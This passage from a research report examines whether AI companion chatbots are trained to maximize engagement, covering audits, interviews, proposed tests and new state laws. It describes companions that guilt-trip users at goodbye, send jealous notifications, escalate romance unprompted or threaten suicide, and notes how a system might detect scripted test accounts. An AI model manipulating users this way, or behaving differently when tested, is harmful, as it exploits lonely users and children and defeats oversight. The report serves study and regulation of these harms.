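The tactics carry different risks for a company. Restraint raised people's inclination to quit by 28 points and neediness raised it by 24, and both made people much more willing to warn others about the app. The hint had no clear effect on either measure, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. According to the HBS AI Institute, people who perceive an intent to manipulate are also less likely to stay because they are curious. The researchers measured what people said they would do about an imaginary app, so the results don't show how many real users leave because of a needy goodbye.

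The audit and the experiments suggest that nobody had carefully tuned these farewells. The hint produced by far the most messages and no detectable backlash, so it should have done best in both a one-day test and a one-year test. Yet it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while neediness and restraint together made up about a third. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, was among the least effective. This argument is rough, because the experiments tested only one line for each tactic, on people new to the app.

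### Why a goodbye is more revealing than a growth curve

A chatbot trained on user approval and one trained to keep people talking tend to give the same warm replies for most of a conversation, but the two kinds of training favor different replies when the user says goodbye. The user has said they want to leave, so a friendly farewell is the reply most likely to please them. The chatbot that developers trained to earn "love" reactions even began ending conversations needlessly. But under a signal like Meta's ten-minute one, a farewell that lets the user go counts as a failure.

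Suppose a chatbot trained for engagement tries to keep the user from leaving after 40% of goodbyes, and one trained on approval does so after 4% (both figures are invented). One such reply is then ten times as likely to come from the first chatbot as from the second, which raises a 50% suspicion of engagement training to 91%. An outsider can also repeat the test 200 times in an afternoon, whereas Vera has only one two-year history.

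Approval training is not the only alternative explanation, which weakens this argument. Many companions play fictional characters, and lovers in fiction often beg, sulk or block the door when a partner tries to leave. A language model that has learned from role-play may continue the scene in the same style. In the audit, the character's grab at the user's arm was written as a stage direction. If role-play models not trained for engagement give clingy replies to 30% of goodbyes, the ratio falls to 40 ÷ 30, or 1.3, and the suspicion rises only to 57%. Repeating the test would measure an app's rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show what the rate would have been without engagement training. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimizing the model, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of training.

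Chai is hard to reconcile with the use of clinginess as a measure of engagement optimization. Its developers published a paper on training for longer conversations and better retention, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. The company may have changed its methods in the two years between that paper and the audit. Even so, ranking the apps by how often they used these tactics when users said goodbye would have put Chai, which had the best-documented engagement training, next to Flourish.

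Text outside the chat is easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues quote a dialogue box in which Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". Someone at the company presumably wrote or approved this standard warning, so role-play data is unlikely to explain it. The warning is good evidence that the company wanted to discourage people from leaving, but it isn't evidence about how it trained its characters.

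### Companions that make the first move

The conversations in the audit were only a few messages long, while Chen and Hiniker studied relationships that had lasted between one month and two years. Their 16 participants came from seven countries and had been 18 to 25 during the relationship. Each gave an interview of about an hour, and 13 also shared material from their chat histories, so the study doesn't rely only on memory. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the participants may not be typical users.

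Like the chatbot that thanked its "human partner" at the end of an essay, other companions escalated relationships unprompted. A 22-year-old ChatGPT user set up a scene in which he and his companion, who weren't yet in a romantic relationship, slept in separate rooms. In its next messages, the companion came to his room and climbed into his bed. A 21-year-old said her Character.AI companion took her to an imaginary playground and "kind of proposed".

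Such moments show who sets the pace, which a growth curve leaves out. Two users might each go from small talk to romance in three months, one because she gradually confided more and the chatbot matched her, the other because the chatbot kept going a step further than he had. Chen and Hiniker recommend that designers have companions match the intimacy a user shows, as social penetration theory would suggest, instead of always pushing for more.

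Participants also described companions that made it hard to leave. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent her notifications, including one asking why she was with a person "and not me right now". A user of the app BIMOBIMO said her AI boyfriend would angrily block her after arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

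In the most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it. Role-play may well explain the threat, because someone had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book. The jealous notifications are harder to explain as role-play, because even if a model wrote the words, someone had to build a system that sends messages to people who aren't using the app. In the BIMOBIMO case, a quarrel that reaches the limit on free messages is weak evidence that anyone planned it, because the limit makes any long exchange profitable.

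Some replies didn't try to keep the user. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, but added that she would always have it. Needy replies also appeared outside companion apps. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". They show convincingly that many companions behave this way, but their claim about design is an inference, because they spoke to users rather than developers and saw only the parts of most chat histories that users chose to share.

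*The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a second paper by Chen and Hiniker (2026) on the same 16 people, follows their relationships with companions from beginning to end. The relationships typically formed when people lacked support or were under pressure, and deepened because intimacy was easy and always available. Some ended when the companion lost its continuity or came to seem inadequate, and people often returned to the companion later or came to see the relationship differently. Chen and Hiniker found this course broadly similar to that of human romances. Someone who plotted only how close these relationships were over time might therefore have noticed nothing unusual. The uninvited advances and jealous notifications show up only in individual messages.

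### Levels, coins and paid romance

In some apps, designers set the pace of a relationship directly and explain the rules to users. Replika awards experience points for chatting, with no daily limit, and these points raise the user's level. Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* tells users that their companion will know them noticeably better by Level 30 and will usually be well established around Level 50, and that more interaction means "a happier Replika with a better mood". According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that mood also depends on gifts and coins, which users can buy. As users level up, Replika gives them daily coins and bonus gems and unlocks features such as image generation.

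If a user became attached while climbing these levels, the attachment would grow gradually because the designers built the levels that way. How fast it grew from week to week would still depend on how much the user chatted.

Some of this gradual progress would happen without an engagement motive. Any system that gathers information about people from their messages will have more of it after thousands of messages than after a few dozen, with or without levels. The levels add a visible reason to keep going, and the mood gives people a reason to feel responsible for the companion if they stay away.

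Payment can also affect how quickly a relationship progresses. Free users can have Replika as a friend, but other relationships, such as romantic partner or mentor, require a subscription, according to Replika's *How do I change my relationship status*. One person might spend three months as a friend before subscribing and starting a romance, while another pays on the first evening. They would describe the bond as forming at very different speeds, even though the company trained and designed the app in the same way for both.

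xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tied escalation to use in Ani, an animated companion for paying users of its Grok chatbot. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes instructions from xAI that describe Ani as "codependent" and expect it to "be explicit and initiate". After a certain level of engagement, Ani becomes more sexually explicit. Here, a companion makes the first move because its developer's written instructions call for it. Someone who had only the chats could easily have put that down to training on engagement data.

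Character.AI rewards regular visits rather than closeness. Anderson (2025) reported in *Character.ai Launches Charms to Enhance User Experience* that users can earn a currency called Charms through daily check-ins and weekly quests. A reviewer on Google Play's *Character AI* page complained that advertisements now appear in the middle of chats unless people pay or "sit around every day getting charms". The company replied in March 2026 that free users could spend Charms on an hour without advertisements. Charms therefore give people a reason to open the app daily even if they feel nothing for any character.

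Timed messages can affect both users' visits and their feelings. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a 20-year-old user of the app Maoxiang knew that her companion's unprompted messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She still came to feel that the companion might need company more than she did, because she thought it could feel alive only when she talked to it.

In apps with features such as points for chatting and rewards for daily check-ins, a bond that forms slowly may still have been engineered. These features are also much better evidence of engagement optimization than how quickly any user's attachment grows, and anyone can look them up. But they show only that the product was designed for engagement, not that the model was trained for it.

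### Inferring rewards from replies

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to study the models more directly. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, looking for a reward that would explain how each chatbot behaved.

The method needs a list of situations, called states, and a list of possible responses, called actions. Here the state is the type of message the user has just sent:

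- distress with an external cause
- internal distress
- a request for help with a personal struggle
- a significant belief about oneself or the world
- anything else

The action is one of seven types of reply. One type covers setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere. The others are expressing care, giving practical advice, asking a follow-up question, validating the user's feelings, agreeing with a belief and doing something else. With five states, that makes 35 combinations, and the inferred reward is a score for each one.

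The model assumes that a chatbot usually, but not always, gives the reply with the highest value:

probability of a reply = e^(value of that reply) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all seven replies

A reply's value includes its own score and the scores likely to follow in the conversation. To work out those later scores, the researchers estimated from the transcripts how often each type of reply led to each type of user message.

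Suppose a chatbot has only three replies to a distressed user, and that a question has a value of 2, advice 1 and a referral 0. It would then ask a question 67% of the time, give advice 24% and refer the user elsewhere 9%. An auditor works backwards from those percentages to the values. But values of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same percentages, so the auditor can learn how strongly the chatbot favours one reply over another, but not the values themselves.

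Even a unique set would not show why the chatbot tends to ask questions. Its developer might have trained it on counsellors' judgements or on whether users write back. If both kinds of training produced the same conversations, the method would infer the same reward.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot recover a platform's training objective from transcripts". It estimates an "effective reward", which describes the combined behaviour of the model, its written instructions and its safety filters. The method can support claims about how a system responds, but not about why it responds that way.

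The transcripts came from two studies by Hwang's team. Users donated the Replika and Character.AI conversations, and the GPT-4.1 conversations came from the team's four-week experiment. Google's Gemini labelled the turns, and it agreed with the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. More than half of the turns came from just 47 Replika conversations, a few of them extremely long. The Character.AI conversations involved 112 different characters, so their average may not describe any one character.

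With those cautions in mind, the three systems responded differently to internal distress. GPT-4.1 gave practical advice more often than Character.AI, by 25 percentage points, and Replika, by 30. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response.

GPT-4.1's replies also changed over the four weeks. When users expressed internal distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. For distress with an external cause, it fell by about 6.5 points a week. After internal distress, the share of replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Nearly all of that increase came from boundary-setting and referral rather than pushback.

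The mix of user messages stayed much the same from week to week, so a change in how often people were distressed doesn't explain the drift. But people may have expressed distress differently as the weeks passed. The chatbot also had a memory of earlier sessions, and may have asked less because it already had more information. Chu and colleagues read the drift as a gradual disengagement from people in distress. Whatever the cause, a chatbot's behaviour can evidently change steadily over a relationship, even with only a minimal prompt meant to bring out its default behaviour.

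Hwang's team had found that participants' attachment rose during the second half of the experiment. Dropouts probably account for part of the rise, but the participants who stayed also seem to have grown more attached to the chatbot, even as it asked distressed users fewer questions and more often sent them elsewhere. Anyone who saw only the rising attachment might have guessed that the chatbot was increasingly optimizing for engagement.

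The audit wasn't designed to detect the tactics that De Freitas and his colleagues found, since none of its seven reply types covers trying to keep a user who wants to leave. Its states also describe only the latest message, not how long the relationship has lasted, so the inferred reward would not reveal a plan to hold back warmth for months.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret follow-up questions, the most important type of reply in this audit. Chu and colleagues treat these questions as good support because they can help a distressed person think instead of brood, and see the decline in GPT-4.1's questions as a loss. Chen and Hiniker list constant follow-up questions under "endless coaxing", as a way of keeping people in the app. Replika's questions to distressed users could be support, coaxing, or both. To tell which, an auditor would need to know whether the questions help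 the people who answer them, and whether Replika's developers kept the questions because they help or because people wrote back.

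## Tests that could detect engagement optimization

An investigator who wants to know whether a developer kept a chatbot's questions because they help people or because people reply to them has to run an experiment or read the company's records. At least five tests would do this, and parts of four already exist, though mostly inside companies or for other products.

| Test | What exists | What is still a proposal |
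|---|---|---|
| Give random users one of two versions and compare whole curves | Companies' A/B tests; trials that varied warmth | An independent trial that varies engagement training |
| Send the same script, changing only a sign of leaving or paying | The farewell audit by De Freitas and his colleagues | Changing one sign at a time, with a control |
| Pause or limit people's access | The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues | The same with chatbots |
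| Look for jumps at trial ends, paywalls and test windows | Apparently nothing on chatbots | All of it |
| Inspect reward models, launch criteria and A/B metrics | Papers that developers chose to publish, and leaks | Inspection by outsiders with full access |

### Two versions over several months

Researchers would train two copies of one base model, one on whether users wrote back or returned and the other on whether users approved of its replies. The second copy needs to be warm too, because a comparison with a dull chatbot would mostly measure the effect of warmth. They would then randomly assign people to a copy, let them talk as much as they liked, and track use, attachment and benefit for several months.

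If engagement training has an effect of its own, people using the engagement-trained copy should talk more or stay longer without being any gladder afterwards that they did. The whole curve matters because the timing of any gap between the copies is a clue to the optimization horizon. A gap that opens in the first week and then closes suggests a short horizon, while one that appears after two months suggests a long one. If the training makes no difference, the curves should roughly overlap.

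The main cause of false alarms is an improvement in the product. For example, people stay longer with a chatbot once it can answer in their own language. The researchers therefore have to measure benefit separately, such as by asking people three months later whether they would choose to spend the time that way again.

They also have to keep track of everyone who leaves. Suppose 1,000 people get each copy. After 12 weeks, 300 still use the engagement-trained copy, with an average attachment of 50 on a 100-point scale, and 200 still use the other, with an average of 58. Among the people who remain, the approval-trained copy seems to produce more attachment. If everyone who left counts as zero, the averages are 15 and 11.6, and the order reverses. (Zero is crude, since people can miss a chatbot they have given up, so it would be better to go on surveying them.)

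Such a trial would replace many of the invented percentages in this report with measurements. It would show how engagement optimization affects a growth curve, but not whether any particular company is optimizing for engagement. Testing a company's product this way would require the company to supply a second version without the suspected reward.

### The same script, with one line changed

Outsiders can run the next test without the company's help. An investigator writes a script and has a program send it to a chatbot many times from fresh accounts. Every message stays the same except the last. In half the conversations the user says they are going to bed, and in the other half they say they have just made tea. Raters then label whether each reply presses the user to stay.

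The farewell audit came close to this, but every conversation in it ended in a goodbye, so it couldn't show how often the same characters would have pressed a user who wasn't leaving.

Suppose 20% of replies press the user to stay after the remark about tea, and 37% do so after the goodbye. The 20% is invented, while 37% is roughly the rate in the farewell audit for the five apps that used such tactics. The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (its significance level). The number of conversations needed in each condition is

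n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.285 × 0.715) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.63)]² ÷ (0.37 − 0.20)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The average of the two rates is 0.285, and 0.715 is one minus that average. The numerator is 3.16 and the denominator is 0.0289, so the investigator needs about 110 conversations in each condition, or 220 in all. Smaller effects require far more conversations, with about 1,100 in each condition needed to detect a rise from 20% to 25%.

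The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but they may not be. If the investigator talks to ten characters 11 times each, and replies from the same character are somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.1), the 110 conversations provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. Someone who checks five apps for six tactics makes 30 comparisons and should expect one or two to look significant by chance.

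A chatbot trained to keep people talking should put more pressure on users to stay when they are about to leave, while one trained on user approval should apply the same pressure as before, or less. The main source of false positives is role-play in which the chatbot imitates fictional lovers who beg their partners to stay.

A test can avoid much of this problem by varying a sign of payment, such as the renewal date. Two accounts on the same plan send identical messages, but one subscription expires tonight and the other has eleven months left. A romantic character has no reason within the story to care about the renewal date. If the character pleads with the user to stay much more often on the account about to lapse, role-play is a poor explanation, and someone has probably connected billing data to what the character says. The accounts must be on the same plan because companies often give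 free users a cheaper model, which might itself behave differently.

Finding no difference would be weak evidence that the company isn't optimizing for engagement. A model trained on whether people wrote back within ten minutes could be thoroughly optimized for engagement without access to anyone's subscription information.

### A pause, with consent

Tests with scripted users can't measure whether people miss a chatbot. To learn whether people return to a chatbot because it is good for them, researchers could ask real users to agree in advance to a week without it, at a random point in the following three months. They would record how often people tried to open the app during the pause and whether they came back afterwards. They would also ask people how their week had gone and compare the answers with those of users whose pause hadn't started. A milder version would limit people to 20 minutes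 a day.

The test has to measure both how hard people try to get back to the app and whether they were benefiting from it, because neither measure is informative alone. Suppose two people each try to open the app 15 times during the pause. One was using it to practise for a Spanish exam and falls behind. The other sleeps better, sees more of a sister and says the week was an improvement, but is back on the app within minutes of the pause ending. If nobody is optimizing for use, the people who try hardest to get back should mostly be those who lost something useful. If the second pattern is much more common with one product than with a similar one, that points towards engagement optimization.

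Habit is the main source of false alarms, because people can keep reaching for something they would rather use less even if nobody designed it to have that effect, as with the web browsers in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Persistence can also come from partial reinforcement, which a chatbot provides by accident when its replies vary in quality. A pause is therefore much better for detecting dependence than for explaining it. To connect the dependence to training, researchers would have to pause both copies in the two-version trial and compare them.

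### Jumps where money or measurement changes

A company's incentives can change overnight when a free trial ends, but feelings seldom do, whether the trial lasts seven days or fourteen. A sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour at that point therefore gives a reason to suspect engagement optimization that a gradual change would not.

An investigator could open scripted accounts on different dates, some with a seven-day trial and some with a fourteen-day one, and send the same messages from each. With no optimization around the end of the trial, the two groups should get similar replies. In an invented example, characters press users on the seven-day trial to stay in 18% of replies on day 5 and 30% on day 7. For users on the fourteen-day trial, the figures are 18% and 19%. The rate rises by 12 points in the first group and one point in the second, so the approaching end of the trial accounts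 for about 11 points of the increase.

Starting the accounts on different dates protects against a false alarm from an update that happens to arrive on the day the trials end. The main source of false alarms is human users, who change their behaviour as an ending approaches. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, although the AI stayed the same. Real users might confide more on the last day, and the chatbot would then answer more warmly. Having the accounts follow a script prevents this.

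Companies' test windows are harder to use because outsiders rarely know when they begin and end. A company that compares versions after seven days has much more reason to favour whatever brings people back on the sixth day than on the ninth. But a model can change its behaviour on a particular day only if it can detect which day it is. The test therefore suits notifications and daily rewards, which follow a schedule, better than the model's replies.

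GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces a California law that, from July 2027, will by default end a child's session with a companion chatbot after one hour and limit chatting to two hours a day. Investigators could then check whether characters become clingier or start leaving stories unfinished in the last few minutes before the one-hour cutoff.

### Inside the company

The most direct test is to look at what the company rewards and how it chooses what to release. *CharacterFlywheel* shows that one large company has the necessary records, and that company published a good deal about them. An inspector with full access wouldn't have to rely on what a company chooses to publish.

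The inspector could begin by testing the reward model on 200 pairs of replies they have written. Both replies in a pair are equally kind and accurate, but one lets the conversation end and the other adds a reason to stay. If the reward model consistently scores the second kind higher, training on it will tend to produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations. A reward model trained to predict approval could give the same scores, since raters may simply like follow-up questions. So the inspector also has to check what the reward model learned to predict, such as a thumbs up, a reply within ten minutes or a visit the next day.

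Launch decisions have to be interpreted differently, because nearly every company counts its active users. The main risk of a false alarm comes from metrics that a company tracks but doesn't use to make decisions. The most informative cases are those in which one model did better on engagement and another did better on quality. Suppose a company chose between two candidate models 20 times, and six of those choices involved this conflict, with return visits as the engagement measure. If return visits had no influence and each of the six choices was a coin toss, the probability of the company picking the more engaging model all six times would be 1 in 64. If it always picked the higher-quality model, return visits probably didn't influence its choices.

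In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Replika and Chai, about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the attorneys general asked the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to let independent auditors examine their models. They also asked companies to publish what they changed in training after a problem, though a letter can't compel companies to meet any of these requests.

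### If developers know that slowness reassures people

All these tests become harder once companies know what investigators look for, and pace is especially easy to fake. Suppose 20% of attached users of optimizing systems bond slowly, compared with 40% of attached users of other systems. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so a slow bond lowers the probability that a system is optimizing from 50% to 33%. Now suppose regulators start to treat slow bonds as a good sign, and companies with half the attached users of optimizing systems slow their characters down until 60% of those users bond slowly. The average across all optimizing systems rises to 40%, so the ratio is 1 and a slow bond no longer changes the probability.

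A developer could disguise engagement optimization with little work by having characters hold back any declaration of love for six weeks while keeping the notifications, daily rewards and pleas at goodbye. The developer could even cite Hwang and colleagues, who recommend a slower start to protect users. Some newcomers would leave because the character seemed cold, so the delay might reduce the company's income, but only if early declarations would have kept them.

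The two-version trial still works despite this trick if researchers judge it by total use and benefit. A company that optimizes for engagement wants extra use, so it can't hide that use from a long enough trial without giving it up. The pause also still works, because slower declarations of love don't change whether people who keep coming back are glad they did.

Slowing the growth of attachment would not hide pleas at goodbye from a scripted user either. But a developer could train the chatbot to say goodbye nicely and keep people using it in some other way, or could try to recognize scripted accounts, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests. Investigators would have to vary their scripts, keep them secret and compare the results with chats that real users donate. Jumps at boundaries are the easiest of these signs to remove, because a company can spread the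 same pressure evenly over the month.

Company records are hard to fake for long, because staff who want to raise engagement need accurate figures on what raises it. But they can still label the rate at which users return "long-term satisfaction", or decide to pursue engagement in a meeting without minutes. An inspector who runs the reward model can test what it rewards without relying on the staff's labels.

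What a company must do to pass a test also matters. If a developer trains a chatbot to let people leave only to satisfy investigators, the chatbot still stops pressuring them to stay when they say goodbye, whereas slowing the growth of attachment may not help users.

### What the law asks someone to prove

American states have begun to restrict some of these practices, mostly for minors. The clauses below differ mainly in whether someone has to prove what the company intended, and none of them depends on how quickly a child grew attached.

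The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) restricts how AI companions may reward users whom the company offering the companion knows or has grounds to think are minors. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from giving these users rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", that are meant to reinforce behaviour or maximize the time the user spends. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

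The words "or otherwise" make the reward schedule almost irrelevant. A plaintiff doesn't need to show that rewards were unpredictable, and showing it wouldn't be enough, because random variation in replies has no purpose. The plaintiff needs evidence of purpose, usually from company records. Read literally, "reinforcing behavior" also covers a companion that praises a ten-year-old for brushing their teeth, though legislators presumably didn't intend that.

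Another clause in the same law is much easier to test. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete an account, the companion must not respond with unsolicited displays of distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy. A tester could check this in an afternoon with a scripted account posing as a 14-year-old's. The operator could still answer that it took reasonable measures and a few bad replies got through, so the rate of bad replies matters as well as the worst example. Someone who suffers a loss or injury because of a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

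Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on the same day. The House version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), required reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship or prolong one, and listed eight examples. They include prompting the minor to come back for companionship, feigning distress at a goodbye, encouraging secrecy from parents and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A transcript would provide much of the evidence for most of these. Others refer to design, such as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", which again raises the question of purpose.

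California has twice considered wording about engagement and then dropped it. The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding any user, adult or child, "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) gave an unsolicited "I miss you" as an example. The clause didn't mention purpose, so it might have covered any chatbot whose replies were delightful on some days and flat on others. It also covered encouraging increased use in general. According to a CalMatters digest, legislators replaced the clause with a duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The governor signed the revised bill that October.

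The second attempt came in 2026 with two parallel bills on children's safety, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Both would have restricted "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined sycophancy as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Because of the word "effect", a prosecutor could have relied on an experiment showing that flattery increased use, without finding a memo in which anyone asked for that. The definition might also have covered a chatbot that became flattering as a by-product of training on approval.

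AB 2023 stalled in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that it moved to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119. AB 2023's sponsors, Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, joined Padilla in writing SB 1119, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, so the legislature seems to have merged the two efforts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

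The signed law requires reasonable measures to prevent praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", discouragement of breaks, and suggestions that a child needs to return often. It doesn't contain the phrase about purpose or effect. It also has no clause on variable rewards, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for one.

| Wording | Status | What someone would have to show |
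|---|---|---|
| Oregon, rewards and affirmations | In force from January 2027 | A purpose of reinforcing behaviour or maximizing time |
| Oregon, guilt at goodbye | In force from January 2027 | What the companion wrote, and a lack of reasonable measures |
| Washington, eight techniques (House version) | Law in force from January 2027 | Mostly what the companion wrote; for some, what the design was for |
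| California SB 243, unpredictable rewards | Dropped in 2025 | The pattern of rewards |
| California SB 1119, "purpose or effect" | Dropped in 2026 | Either the aim or the result |
| California SB 1119, disproportionate praise | In force from July 2027 | What the companion wrote, and a lack of reasonable measures |

Purpose still matters under SB 1119 when a court sets the penalty. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. An internal message showing that staff wanted the flattery could therefore triple the maximum penalty.

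SB 1119 also comes close to requiring the inspection of company records. An earlier draft would have required independent audits every year. Under the signed law, companies already offering a chatbot to children must be audited by January 2029 and every two years after that. They must also be audited before any major change that their own assessment links to a higher risk for children. Auditors get access to all the documents they reasonably need. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause.

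The auditors check compliance with the child safety rules, not whether anyone optimized for engagement. But an auditor who wants to know whether a company took reasonable measures against flattery has good reason to ask which responses its reward model scores highly. Companies with gross revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

### Is the wording too vague?

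Industry groups have objected that such laws don't tell companies what to avoid. In 2025, a coalition that included TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 243 defines companion chatbots to include systems capable of "meeting a user's social needs", and asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews would count. The legislature's committee staff replied that "social needs" is an established term in psychology for the need to belong, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family. A mock interview wouldn't normally amount to that kind of relationship. The staff added that remembering earlier conversations belongs in the definition because that is how a chatbot builds rapport.

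That exchange concerned which products the law covers, not the clause on rewards. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, raised the problem of proof more directly in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). It argued that nobody had defined "excessive praise", so courts would have to argue over tone, context and intent, and cautious companies would suppress harmless conversation. It asked for objective, testable rules, such as a duty to disclose that the chatbot isn't human.

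This criticism is fair for the phrase about praise but much weaker for the bans on guilt at goodbye, because the raters in the farewell audit agreed closely on which replies were manipulative. Praise can also be measured, though less precisely. An investigator could submit the same mediocre poem to a chatbot 100 times and have teachers judge whether the compliments fit. Legislators could write a threshold for such a test into a regulation, though companies would then have a precise target to train for. Precise rules can also draw objections, as in 2026, when a coalition led by the same Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 partly because it found the bill too prescriptive.

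### Testing people who are attached

Pausing access tells researchers the most about the users it is most likely to hurt. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described being without GPT-4o as "crushing", and some users turn to an AI companion because they have nobody else. Companies withdraw and alter models for other reasons, but that doesn't entitle researchers to do the same for an experiment.

Researchers can reduce the risk by excluding people who are suicidal or in a crisis, keeping the pause short, beginning with a daily limit instead of a complete break, and letting anyone end the pause at once without losing their payment. They should make sure the same companion, with its memories, is there afterwards. Someone should also be available to talk to participants during the week, although this would make the pause easier to bear and so change what the researchers are measuring.

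These precautions make the result less representative. The most attached users are the most likely to refuse, fail the screening or end the pause early, so the study will probably understate how much people depend on the product. Researchers should report how many people dropped out at each stage and treat ending the pause early as one of the study's outcomes.

Consent is also difficult because people who know the exact date of a pause may grow sad beforehand, as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did when their month was ending. If researchers say that a pause will come but not when, they avoid a build-up to one date, but some participants may worry for three months. Researchers could reasonably compromise by explaining the whole design, including why the date is a surprise, and giving a day's notice.

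The two-version trial has an ethical problem because half the participants get a chatbot that researchers have trained to be hard to leave. A review board would want limits on daily use and a rule for stopping early if people in that group started to do worse, but both would hide some of the effect.

Testing with scripted users avoids the risk of hurting real people. Scripted users can also stand in for children, whom the new laws are mainly meant to protect and who would be the hardest to justify including in a withdrawal test. But a test with a scripted 14-year-old can only show what a companion writes when a child tries to leave, not whether a real 14-year-old would laugh at the message, feel guilty or stay up late.
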